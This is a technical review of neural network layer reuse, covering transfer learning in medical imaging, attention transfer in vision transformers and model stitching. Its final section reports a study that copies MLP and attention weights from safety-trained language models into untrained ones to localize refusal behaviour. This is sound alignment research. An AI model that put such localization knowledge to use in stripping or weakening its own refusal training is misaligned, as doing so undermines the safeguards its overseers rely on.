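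When A's layers kept learning with the rest of the network during fine-tuning, the hybrids beat the original B networks, which the researchers had not expected. The gain was 1.6 points on average, and 2.1 points with at least five copied layers. Controls trained for just as long did not improve in the same way, so longer training does not explain the gain. Copying from A still helped after 450,000 further training steps. It is less certain that copying more layers helps more. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, reports that later researchers repeated the experiment with the best fine-tuning settings they could find, and that copying more layers did not generally give better results.

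### Medical images and the scale of the weights

Hospitals and laboratories have few labelled scans, so their engineers often start from a network trained on ImageNet. The usual explanation for why this helps is that the network reuses its detectors for edges, textures and shapes. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation on about 250,000 photographs of retinas and 223,000 chest X-rays.

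For retinal images, each network's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks an eye needing referral above one that does not. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with about 24 million weights, scored 96.4 per cent when training started from random weights and 96.7 per cent when it started from ImageNet weights. A network about one twentieth of the size scored 95.8 per cent either way. On chest X-rays, starting from ImageNet weights raised scores for some diseases and slightly lowered them for others.

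The ImageNet weights did make training much faster. To find out why, Raghu and colleagues replaced the trained weights in each layer with random ones that had the same mean and variance. This destroyed every filter and kept only the scale of the weights. Training was still much faster than from an ordinary random start. Randomly shuffling a layer's trained weights worked about as well.

Scale matters because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output. If each layer in a simple stack of 50 shrank the signal by a tenth, only about 0.5% of it would remain at the end, and the corrections travelling back would shrink similarly. Modern networks have normalisation steps and shortcuts that reduce this problem, but the starting scale can still affect how quickly they learn.

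The effect on final scores was smaller and depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 retina photographs, ResNet-50 scored 93.3 from an ordinary random start, 94.4 with only the scale of the ImageNet weights copied, and 94.8 with the weights themselves. The scale alone therefore gave about 73 per cent of the gain. With 100,000 photographs the three scores were 95.9, 95.8 and 96.0, so neither method made much difference. The finding that scale can replace learned features therefore applies mainly to training speed.

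The features that mattered were close to the input. Copying only the first layer sped up training more than adding any later layer did. But when Raghu and colleagues instead filled the first layer with Gabor filters computed from a formula, at the same overall scale, the network learned just as well. It benefited from edge detectors, but they did not have to come from ImageNet training. On the causal-role account of function, the computed and copied filters do the same job, although only the copied ones came from training.

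The same experiments show why an unchanged layer shouldn't be assumed to be a reused one. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed little during training on retinal images, even when they started from random weights. A large network may have so much spare capacity that some layers hardly need to change. A much smaller network changed more, and training erased some of the Gabor filters copied into it.

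Raghu and colleagues also tested whether separating layers that were trained together hurts performance, and found no such damage. They froze the lower layers of an ImageNet model and started the upper layers from either their ImageNet weights or random weights. After training on medical images, both versions did about equally well. They attribute this to the upper layers having to change so much for medical images that their original fit with the lower layers helps little. This is plausible, and it would mean that fragile co-adaptation is mostly a problem when the new task is close to the old one.

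### Images cut up and shuffled

Researchers can also disrupt the patterns in the images rather than the features in the weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. They cut each image into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks still contain parts of objects, such as eyes and wheels, but shuffling one-pixel blocks preserves only the pixel values and removes the edges and shapes that a network could detect.

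As the blocks got smaller, accuracy fell for every network. The advantage of starting from ImageNet weights shrank for photographs and clip art, as expected if it came from reused features, but it did not shrink steadily for line drawings. Networks with ImageNet weights learned shuffled images at a fairly stable speed as the blocks shrank, while those with random weights slowed down drastically.

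Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics, meaning the distribution of pixel values. Raghu and colleagues copied statistics of the weights, not of the images. The shuffling experiment shows that something other than shape detection helps, but it doesn't identify which property of the weights is responsible, though scale is an obvious candidate.

The researchers also started fine-tuning from networks saved at different stages of ImageNet training. The gain in fine-tuning speed stopped growing after about 10 passes through the training images, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the 60th pass. This is good evidence that pretraining has two separate benefits, and that the gain in speed does not depend on the later refinement of features.

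A reused layer can help by passing on useful features or merely by giving training a better starting point. Comparing a trained layer with ordinary random weights cannot separate these effects, because the weights differ in scale as well as in the features they encode. Researchers may then credit the features with the whole difference. Random weights of the same scale as the trained ones are a fairer comparison.

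### Vision transformers and smaller datasets

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison on five medical datasets and four kinds of network, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The retina scores measure agreement with the correct disease grade, and the lymph node scores are AUCs written as fractions.

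| Network and images | Random start | Scale only | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 327,680 lymph node images | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| ResNet-50, 3,662 retina images | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| DeiT-S, 327,680 lymph node images | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| DeiT-S, 3,662 retina images | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |

The first row matches Raghu and colleagues' finding that there is little gain and that scale accounts for nearly all of it. In the other rows, most or all of the gain depends on the learned features. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the earlier result was an isolated case, found with convolutional networks on large datasets that look unlike ImageNet. Their conclusion is broadly convincing, but the two studies disagree about ResNet-50 on small sets of retina photographs, where scale gave about 73 per cent of the gain in one study and 7 per cent in the other.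 The studies used different photographs, scores and training settings, so neither figure is a safe general estimate.

Vision transformers probably depend more on trained weights than convolutional networks do because their design assumes less about images. A convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels, while a transformer has to learn from examples that nearby patches matter. Copying trained weights into only the first few blocks of DeiT-S sharply improved performance. In the convolutional networks, the benefit was spread more evenly over the layers.

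They also restored one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning. Restoring the later layers of ResNet-50 hurt performance, so fine-tuning had changed them in ways the medical task needed. The vision transformers still performed well whichever layer was restored. Some of their later layers may have worked with the old weights only because they did very little, since a version of DeiT with only the first 5 of its 12 blocks did about as well as the whole network. Researchers therefore have to remove a layer as well as restore it to tell whether it was reused without reshaping or did little.

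Two copies of a network fine-tuned from the same weights also strongly resemble each other. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the similarity of their activations on chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first main stage of ResNet-50, the two copies scored 0.82 with each other and 0.46 with their donor, while a copy and a network trained from scratch scored about 0.001. By the last stage, the copies scored 0.16 with each other and 0.05 with the donor. The two copies also made similar mistakes, which matters for whether a donor's biases survive reuse.

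Their weights had stayed close enough to mix. The researchers took weighted averages of the two,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are all the weights of each network and λ runs from 0 to 1. The averaged networks worked about as well as the two originals, and sometimes slightly better. Averages of two networks trained from scratch did much worse, even if both had started from the same random weights. Pretraining seems to settle a network into a region of good solutions that fine-tuning does not leave.

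### Large pretrained vision models

Many vision models that engineers now reuse are transformers trained on huge image collections without class labels. Their early layers still look general. *ViT-Split* (2025) compared features in one such model, Meta's DINOv2, after its original training and after adaptation to other tasks. The early layers picked out similar fine detail in each case. In deeper layers, features adapted for marking out objects covered the objects themselves, while those adapted for detecting objects concentrated on corners and boundaries.

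In some models, though, the late layers remain useful for many tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor with seven billion weights and tests the output of every layer. Classification improved steadily up to the last layer. Estimating depth, tracking objects and matching points in three dimensions worked best around layer 32, but only slightly better than at the last layer. A model trained without class labels has no final layer devoted to a fixed list of classes, which may be why its last layers remain widely useful. Even so, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that the best layer to read from is earlier when the new images differ more from the training images. That fits the larger losses Yosinski and colleagues found in upper layers when they moved between man-made and natural things.

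*Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that even the first two layers of pretrained ResNets often transfer poorly, especially where the new images have different fine-scale patterns. The effect may be small. In one example, fine-tuning the first layer on bird photographs raised its average response to the bird only from 0.268 to 0.284. The pretraining method also matters. In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026), a model called SMIT kept similar features in its low and middle layers when fine-tuned on CT scans and changed mainly near the top, but other pretraining methods gave different patterns. Similarity between features before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model uses the pretrained ones, for the reason Raghu and colleagues found.

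*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) explains some of this variety by adjusting how closely a new image task was related to the old one. Accuracy after reuse rose steadily as the tasks, and the features they needed, became more correlated. The best choice of layers to retrain also depended on those correlations, so the general layers don't end at a fixed depth. Engineers rarely know the correlations in advance.

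A later study bears on the finding about separated neighbours. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) transferred only a donor's attention patterns to an untrained recipient, which then learned its own features. The recipient did about as well as a network fine-tuned from all the donor's weights, but fell behind on images unlike its training set. The researchers concluded that the features learned in pretraining are not essential.

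That conclusion depends on the donor. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 donors from 11 families. Copying and freezing the attention weights helped with seven families, by up to 13.9 points. With the other four, including DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP, the recipient did up to 5.1 points worse than one trained from scratch. Li and colleagues had tested only donors from the successful group. The failure persisted when the recipient was trained to imitate the attention patterns instead of copying the weights, even with five times as much training.

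The four families where transfer failed have extra parts for scaling, normalisation or position that the standard recipient lacks. Qin and colleagues added those parts to the recipient with random weights, and attention transfer then helped in all four families. In recipients trained from scratch, the same parts lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points, so they don't explain the improvement by themselves. In these families, the donor's attention weights helped only when the recipient had the kinds of parts they had been trained with, even though it had to learn new weights for those parts.

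Feed-forward (MLP) weights transferred more easily. When the researchers kept training every weight, starting with DINOv2's attention weights lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, starting with its MLP weights raised it by 3.9, and starting with both raised it by 5.7. The attention weights thus helped only when copied with the MLP weights they had trained with, much as one would expect from co-adaptation. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) finds a similar contrast when the recipient uses linear attention, which needs less computation to mix information between patches. Copied attention weights could do worse than random ones in that setting, while copied MLP weights gave most of the benefit of pretraining.

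These gains do not yet show that the MLP weights kept their old function. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) traces one apparent benefit of pretraining to a network's fully connected weights, which had grown larger during pretraining. Larger weights can speed up learning by producing larger training updates, and rescaling the weights removed the benefit. Comparing copied MLP weights with random weights of equal scale would help test whether scale also explains the gains here.

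## The front of one network joined to the back of another

Yosinski and colleagues cut a network in two and trained new upper layers to work with the old lower ones. Model stitching allows much less adjustment. Researchers join the front of one trained network to the back of another, freeze both halves, and train only a small connector between them. If the hybrid classifies images well, the front must be producing something the back can use. Many researchers took such results as evidence that the two networks represent the same things. But later experiments also produced working hybrids from networks trained on unrelated tasks, and even with random numbers in place of the front.

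### How researchers make the join

Take two trained image classifiers, A and B. The donor, A, supplies its first i layers, written A≤i. The recipient, B, keeps only the layers after layer j, written B>j. With a connector T between them, the hybrid turns an image x into class scores by computing

h(x) = B>j(T(A≤i(x)))

During training, the loss measures how far these scores are from the correct labels, and its gradient passes back through B's frozen layers to update the connector. The researchers then compare the hybrid's accuracy on new images with B's.

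If the hybrid does about as well as B, the researchers call the networks stitchable at that depth.

The connector must be too weak to solve the task by itself. In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels, one for each filter. The usual connector takes the list of channel values a at one position on the grid and computes

a′ = Wa + b

with the same W and b at every position. At an early cut, a small network for reading digits might have 64 channels of 7 × 7 positions, which makes 3,136 numbers. The connector's W then has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, whereas an unrestricted linear map between two lists of that length would have about 9.8 million. Even the small connector can reorder channels or undo a rotation of them, so networks that differ only in their internal coordinates should pass the test.

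### From joining to sameness

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 to study whether different networks' representations are equivalent. In 2021, a group led by Adrián Csiszárik and another made up of Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak developed it into a measure of similarity. Both groups joined networks trained on the same task under different settings, such as different random initial weights, and the joined networks lost very little accuracy.

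Bansal and colleagues joined networks of the same design at matching depths. They argued that the join would fail if the two networks had very different internal representations. They also proposed that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and called this the Anna Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. Their evidence came mainly from comparing the geometry of activations, but they also cited successful joins.

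Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, object that this reasoning confuses two kinds of similarity. Two networks are functionally similar if one's activations can replace the other's and the output is still right. They are informationally similar if they rely on the same patterns in the input. One network might identify birds by song and another by appearance. Two others might both use photographs, one relying on shape and the other on plumage. All four could name the right bird. In Cummins's terms, the test measures a single capacity, naming the right class, and parts that work differently can contribute to it.

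### Joins at mismatched depths

If a successful join is a sign of shared content, a layer should join well to its counterpart in another network and badly to distant layers. In *Model Stitching*, Adriano Hernandez and colleagues tested this with 16 small ResNets of ten to eighteen layers. They trained each to more than 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, they joined every block of the donor to every block of the recipient.

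Each donor layer joined well to every recipient layer at the same relative depth or earlier. The researchers had expected it to join well to only one or two layers at about the same depth. For layer i of I in the donor and layer j of J in the recipient, accuracy was high whenever j/J ≤ i/I. Activations from near the end of one network could enter near the start of another, pass through almost all of its layers, and still lead to the right class. Joins from an early layer to a much later one worked poorly.

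Hybrids with an untrained half scored low, except at some joins that used only a few untrained layers, so the connectors alone do not explain the scores of hybrids with two trained halves. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the networks may preserve most of an image's detail to the end, that the connector may need to pass on only the class, or that the connector "hacks" the recipient with unrealistic activations.

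To look for hacking, they trained other connectors to reproduce the recipient's usual activations. The task-trained connectors' output was usually further from those activations, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, so they left open whether the task-trained connectors were hacking.

### Activations unlike those in training

Clearer evidence came from András Balogh and Márk Jelasity in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They compared the usual method, which trains the connector on the classification loss, with direct matching, which ignores the labels and chooses the connector that minimises

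‖T(A≤i(x)) − B≤j(x)‖

This is the distance between the connector's output and the activations that B itself produces for the same image.

Two simple tests compared the methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Within one network, a method should find each layer most similar to itself. Between two networks of the same design, it should match each layer to the one at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of layers each method identified correctly.

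| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss, judged by accuracy | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |

When the connectors were trained with task loss, most transformer layers appeared more similar to another layer than to themselves. Task loss identified the correct layer barely more often than guessing among the 12 blocks would, which is about 8 per cent of the time. Every connector had started from the direct-matching solution, which matches each layer to itself perfectly, so training on the task must have moved the connectors away from that solution.

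To find out where they had moved, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the activations that the layer produces for CIFAR-10 photographs from those it produces for unrelated images. They then applied the detectors to the connectors' output. For most joins trained on task loss, the detector could separate this output from B's normal activations almost perfectly, although the hybrids were usually very accurate. This happened even at some joins between a layer and itself, where the connector initially changed nothing.

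In Millikan's terms, B's layers were working outside their normal conditions and still giving right answers. Abnormal inputs led to failure on Ariane 5, but nobody had adjusted those inputs to produce a particular result. Training on task loss adjusts the inputs to B's layers so that the layers produce right answers.

### Colour, birdsong and random noise

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks could be joined when they used clearly different information. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background colour, so that a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. To control which cue each network learned, they trained some networks on digits with random background colours, where only shape predicted the label. They trained others to identify the colour behind a random digit, and a third group on plain patches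 of colour. All the networks scored above 98 per cent on the images in which colour and digit matched.

They then used a connector to join the front of each network to the back of a shape network, and trained and tested the connector on the matched images. Every hybrid was more accurate than the shape network itself, at all five positions where they cut the networks. The usual interpretation would be that colour networks and shape networks represent the same things.

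The colour network's front might have let some information about shape through, even though the network never needed it. To rule this out, the researchers joined the colour-patch network to a network trained on ordinary grey digits, and trained and tested the connector only on colour patches, which contained no digits. The grey-digit network scored 99.0 per cent on its own task, and the hybrids scored 100 per cent on colours at every join position.

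Finally, they removed the donor. They generated ten random lists of numbers, one for each class, and trained the connector on 6,000 noisy copies of each. The back of the shape network also sorted these well enough to pass the test.

Bansal and colleagues trained the connector on a task that both networks had learned. These last two experiments prevent information from leaking, but they change the task. The experiment that follows the original method allows leaks. Neither kind of experiment is decisive alone, but together they make it hard to argue that two networks must share content to be joined successfully.

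Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50 networks and harder images. Each result comes from one run with untuned settings. The baseline is the recipient's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the recipient's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with misleading textures, so networks trained on it have to rely more on shape.

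| Front → back | First join | Third join | Fifth join | Before the final classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 61.53 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61 | 17.60 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15.40 | 25.00 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |

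Not every pair can be joined. The Stylized network never came close to the ImageNet baseline, perhaps because it had not learned its own task very well. Noise failed at the first two positions but passed easily at later ones. Telling well-separated clusters apart is much easier than recognising a thousand kinds of object, so the scores of 100 per cent for Noise don't mean that noise is a better input than photographs.

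The researchers also found signs that the connector improves accuracy by itself. Joining the shape network to itself made it more accurate. When they swapped donors and recipients in the earlier pairs, the new hybrids also beat their recipients at some depths. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better representation, because each network in such a pair would then have to be better than the other.

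### How a label gets through without the content

Clustering offers a simple explanation. Suppose that a front produces activations that gather around one centre μₖ for each class k. There will usually be some activations vₖ for which B's back outputs class k. The connector then only has to make

Wμₖ + b ≈ vₖ

for every class. Ten random centres in 3,136 dimensions are almost certain to be independent enough for an unrestricted map of this kind to exist. The usual connector is more limited because it uses the same W at every position, but it also has many acceptable targets, since any vₖ that yields the right class will do. The equation does not depend on what the centres represent. They can come from digits, colours or a random-number generator.

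At the last join position, the result is exact. All that remains of B there is a linear classifier, which computes Va + c from a list of activations a. With the connector in front of it, the calculation becomes

V(Wa + b) + c = (VW)a + (Vb + c)

If the rows of V are independent, training can turn VW into any matrix of the right size. Training the connector is then equivalent to training a new classifier on A's activations, so B's old classifier doesn't limit what the hybrid can do. This makes the birdsong result much less surprising. The hybrid's single best guess beat the baseline only at this position, and its front came from a network that had already learned the ten kinds of photograph. The noise result is stronger evidence, because the noise also passed through several of B's frozen blocks.

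Smith and colleagues showed most directly that a connector can reassign classes. They cut a digit network in two and trained a connector to rejoin the halves with every label shifted by one, so that a 0 had to come out as a 1 and a 1 as a 2. A connector that changed nothing would have been wrong almost every time. The rejoined network matched the original's accuracy at several cut positions, especially the later ones, and other shifts worked too. Both halves kept their original weights, so the connector alone made the activations for a 0 lead to the answer 1.

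When the researchers added more noise around the random centres, the clusters overlapped and accuracy fell, as the explanation predicts. They found something similar with image-generating networks when they joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothes to a decoder trained on digits. The hybrid turned the clothes into recognisable digits.

### Stricter tests

Direct matching prevents the label shift because the connector has to reproduce B's own activations for the same image. It can be too strict, though, because it penalises errors equally in all directions, including those that B's later layers hardly use. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of different cues. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Ioannis Athanasiadis and colleagues marked CIFAR-10 photographs with pixels whose colour gave away the class. A donor trained on the marked photographs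 did barely better than chance on unmarked ones. They joined it to a recipient trained on ordinary photographs, training the connector on marked ones. Even with direct matching, the hybrid's predictions agreed closely with the recipient's at deep joins.

Their own test checks which differences between images A's front ignores.

1. They record the activations that A's front produces for a photograph x.
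2. They start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until A's front produces almost the same activations. This gives a new image, x′.
3. They show x′ to the whole of B and record the result.
4. They train the connector to make the hybrid treat x′ as B did.
5. They test the hybrid on ordinary images.

If A and B rely on the same features, B should respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the connector can learn a useful translation. If A relies only on marked pixels, x′ may contain none of the features B uses to identify cats. The connector then learns to map A's activations for cats to the wrong output. The test does not work if the researchers train on the correct labels, because x′ has the same label as x.

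Under this test, agreement between the pixel-trained donor and the ordinary recipient quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. It fell much less when a network was joined to itself, and by an intermediate amount when the two networks differed only in their random initial weights. The test also largely stopped connectors from using marked pixels that neither network had seen in training. Balogh and Jelasity had earlier found that ordinary networks could be joined to networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The stricter test showed differences between these two kinds of network.

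However, the test may exaggerate differences between networks. The images x′ start as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so two networks could disagree about them and still use the same features in real pictures. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the results against.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that a join has to work in both directions. Let L_hybrid be the hybrid's classification loss with the best available connector, and L_B the loss of the original B. They prove that

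usable information in B that A lacks = max(0, L_hybrid − L_B)

where the information is about the labels, and "usable" means that the permitted connectors and B's fixed back can extract it. A result of zero shows that A's activations contain everything about the labels that this measure finds in B's. It does not show the reverse. A layer's input can always be joined to the layer's output, for example, because the layer itself makes the conversion. The output may have lost details that would be needed to go back.

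The researchers divided each hybrid's accuracy by its recipient's own accuracy, in both directions, and took the lower ratio. Across 58 networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, the two directions often gave quite different results. The researchers did not test transformers.

Even when joining the networks works in both directions, the test can't show whether each one uses colour or shape if the two always go together. If each digit has its own background colour, either cue is enough to identify the digit, so neither network has information about the label that the other lacks. The networks are equivalent for this task, but they may use different features. To find out, researchers would need images in which the cues conflict, such as a 7 on the background that used to go with 3.

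The result also depends on how detailed the task is. Almudévar and Ortega compared networks trained on 100 classes of photograph, then grouped the classes into 20 broader categories. With rare exceptions, the networks looked at least as similar on the broad categories as on the fine ones. Reconstructing the whole image is the most demanding task. If two networks' activations contain the same information about the image, they also contain the same information about any label that depends only on the image, but the reverse does not hold.

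All of these tests still need controls on the connector itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests putting an untrained network in front of the connector to measure how much the connector learns by itself.

### Joining DINOv2 to SigLIP2

Engineers may not care whether two networks represent the same things if a hybrid of them is useful. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer. With more complex, nonlinear connectors, the hybrid came near the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet. The connectors' extra flexibility makes the result weaker evidence that the two networks have similar representations, but Traft was not trying to show that.

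In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested large models pretrained on different data and with different methods. They focused mainly on DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Google's SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text. The versions they used both have 24 layers. The connector was a small two-layer network, and the main task was to classify satellite images.

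The researchers trained the connector in three ways:

- Layer matching makes the connector's output resemble the recipient's own activations at the join.
- Final matching makes the hybrid's features at the end of the network resemble the recipient's.
- Task-loss training uses the correct labels for the satellite images.

The choice of training method mattered most when the networks were joined near the input. With the first two layers of DINOv2 joined to the rest of SigLIP2, task loss alone gave 25.1 per cent accuracy, layer matching gave 49.4 and final matching gave 51.4. Final matching followed by task loss gave 51.7. For comparison, a linear classifier trained on the output of the whole frozen model scored 53.5 for SigLIP2 and 46.7 for DINOv2.

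Layer matching left very small errors at the join, but the recipient's frozen layers could enlarge them, especially when many layers followed. With task loss, the gradients have to pass back through all those layers to reach the connector, and Mai and colleagues think this makes the connector hard to train from a random start.

Balogh and Jelasity consider a failed join good evidence that two representations differ if the connector was trained with task loss, whereas Smith and colleagues warn that training may have missed a good connector. The layer 2 result shows that this warning was justified, because better training doubled the accuracy with the same halves and the same type of connector.

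Deeper joins did better. With final matching followed by task loss, the DINOv2–SigLIP2 hybrid joined at layer 22 scored 71.8, 18.3 points above SigLIP2 with only a linear classifier. But the connector had also learned from labelled satellite images, so part of the gain might not have come from DINOv2. To check this, Mai and colleagues joined each model to itself using the same type of connector, depth and training.

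| Front → back | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 (control) | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 (control) | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

The control, SigLIP2 joined to itself at layer 22, scored 68.9, so the trained connector accounts for 15.4 points of the 18.3-point gain. Replacing SigLIP2's front with DINOv2's added the other 2.9. Without the control, most of the connector's effect would have looked like a benefit of combining the models.

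Both hybrids beat both controls at every depth in the table. The margins are larger at layer 6, but the controls are weaker there. DINOv2 joined to itself scored 41.5, below its 46.7 with no connector, so training had not found a connector that left the model undamaged. Layer 22, where the controls are strong, is a better guide to the benefit of combining the two models, and the benefit there is modest.

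The hybrids also beat both controls in identifying animal species and in marking out objects in scenes. They usually did so in identifying types of aircraft, but fell short in two cases, by 0.5 and 0.2 points. The hybrid did well when CLIP, the weaker model in these tests, supplied the back and a stronger model supplied the front. When CLIP supplied the front, the hybrid improved on CLIP but did not match the stronger recipient. This fits Almudévar and Ortega's account, because later layers cannot recover information that the front has discarded.

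Sharing layers between models can also save time and memory. Running four image models separately took 96.2 milliseconds per image and about 6.1 gigabytes of memory. When the four shared their first 14 layers, with connectors leading to separate upper layers, this fell to 43.9 milliseconds and 3.1 gigabytes. In a system that passes image features to a language model, a similar arrangement kept 84 per cent of the benefit of a second image model while using 39 per cent of the extra resources.

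### Whether the joined halves still do the same work

The label-passing explanation fits these hybrids less well than the noise experiments. Final matching uses no labels, and the features it has to reproduce describe much more than a class. Mai and colleagues also trained connectors on 1.1 million general images and tested them on satellite and animal photographs. At layer 22, these connectors did about as well as connectors trained on the task's own images, and in one case 2.2 points better. A connector that had learned only to sort one set of classes would be unlikely to work this well on other images. Final matching also kept the activations at the join close to the recipient's usual ones, so there is less reason to suspect the abnormal inputs that Balogh and Jelasity found.

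It is uncertain whether the two halves still function as they did in their original networks. DINOv2's frozen front produces the same activations as before, and the hybrid's advantage over the SigLIP2 control is good evidence that those activations contribute something useful. On the causal-role account, the front therefore has a role in classifying satellite images. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether SigLIP2's upper layers process a feature from DINOv2 as they would the corresponding feature from SigLIP2's own front.

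The gain in accuracy is a reason to doubt that the match is exact. Mai and colleagues point out that a connector that perfectly reproduced SigLIP2's own activations would make the hybrid behave like SigLIP2 joined to itself, with little room to do better. The improvement probably comes from information in DINOv2's activations that SigLIP2's front does not supply. SigLIP2's upper layers would then be using features they did not receive in training, which is closer to co-option than to unchanged function. More direct evidence would come from applying the invariance test to these hybrids and measuring how each upper layer's activations change when DINOv2 replaces SigLIP2's front.

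## Refusal weights copied into a model without safety training

When one model is a fine-tuned version of another, engineers can copy weights directly between them, without the connector that model stitching needs. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used this method to look for the weights that make a language model refuse harmful requests. They copied selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and counted how often the resulting models refused.

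### Two pairs of models

In the DeepSeek pair, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and about seven billion weights. The donor, RealSafe-R1-7B, is the same model after safety training. For that training, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *RealSafe-R1*) gave harmful requests to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 with an instruction to refuse when it found a clear risk, and kept about 15,000 answers that ended in a refusal. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on each answer once, using 128 answers per step, for a total of fewer than 120 weight updates.

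In Zong and colleagues' Llama pair, the recipient is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a Llama 3.1 model that a developer fine-tuned on a safety dataset. Both models have 32 layers and about eight billion weights.

The DeepSeek recipient already refuses some harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. The recipient fully refused 35.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts, compared with 98.0 per cent for the donor. The donor's Hugging Face page, *RealSafe-R1-7B*, lists rates of 55 per cent for the recipient and nearly 100 per cent for the donor on another set of prompts. The transplant therefore tests whether copied weights can strengthen the recipient's existing tendency to refuse.

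### Choosing the prompts

The harmful requests came from three collections called TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. From each, Zong and colleagues kept up to 30 prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. On a set of 30, the recipient therefore scores 0 and the donor 30, and a hybrid with h refusals has a recovery fraction of

R = (h − 0) / (30 − 0) = h/30

For example, nineteen refusals give an R of 0.63. The gap between donor and recipient is as wide as it can be, so R avoids the problem of small denominators. But the sets leave out every prompt that the recipient already refuses, so R would not show if a transplant made the hybrid answer some of those prompts.

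Text generation is also partly random, so the same model can refuse a borderline prompt on one run and answer it on the next. A prompt that the recipient refuses half the time would enter the set only if the recipient answered it during selection, and the unchanged recipient would still refuse it half the time on a second run. Running the recipient again on the chosen prompts would measure this effect, but Zong and colleagues report no such control. They also stopped answers at 1,200 tokens when choosing prompts and at 2,000 when testing hybrids, which gave the hybrids more room to reach a refusal.

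A larger test on the DeepSeek pair used 100 harmful prompts that passed the same filter. The model refused eight prompts whether the researchers copied the first five layers, five middle layers, the last five layers, or all the attention weights. The matching counts may be a coincidence, but a few refusals might also appear whatever the researchers copy.

### MLP weights and attention weights

The table gives the number of refusals out of 30. The rows for half the layers include both kinds of weight.

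| Weights copied | DeepSeek pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The MLP weights did better than the attention weights in every comparison. On the 100 prompts, the model refused 61 times with the MLP weights and 8 times with the attention weights, a difference far too large to come from chance variation between runs. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted only those that explicitly refused because of harm, so garbled output cannot explain the scores.

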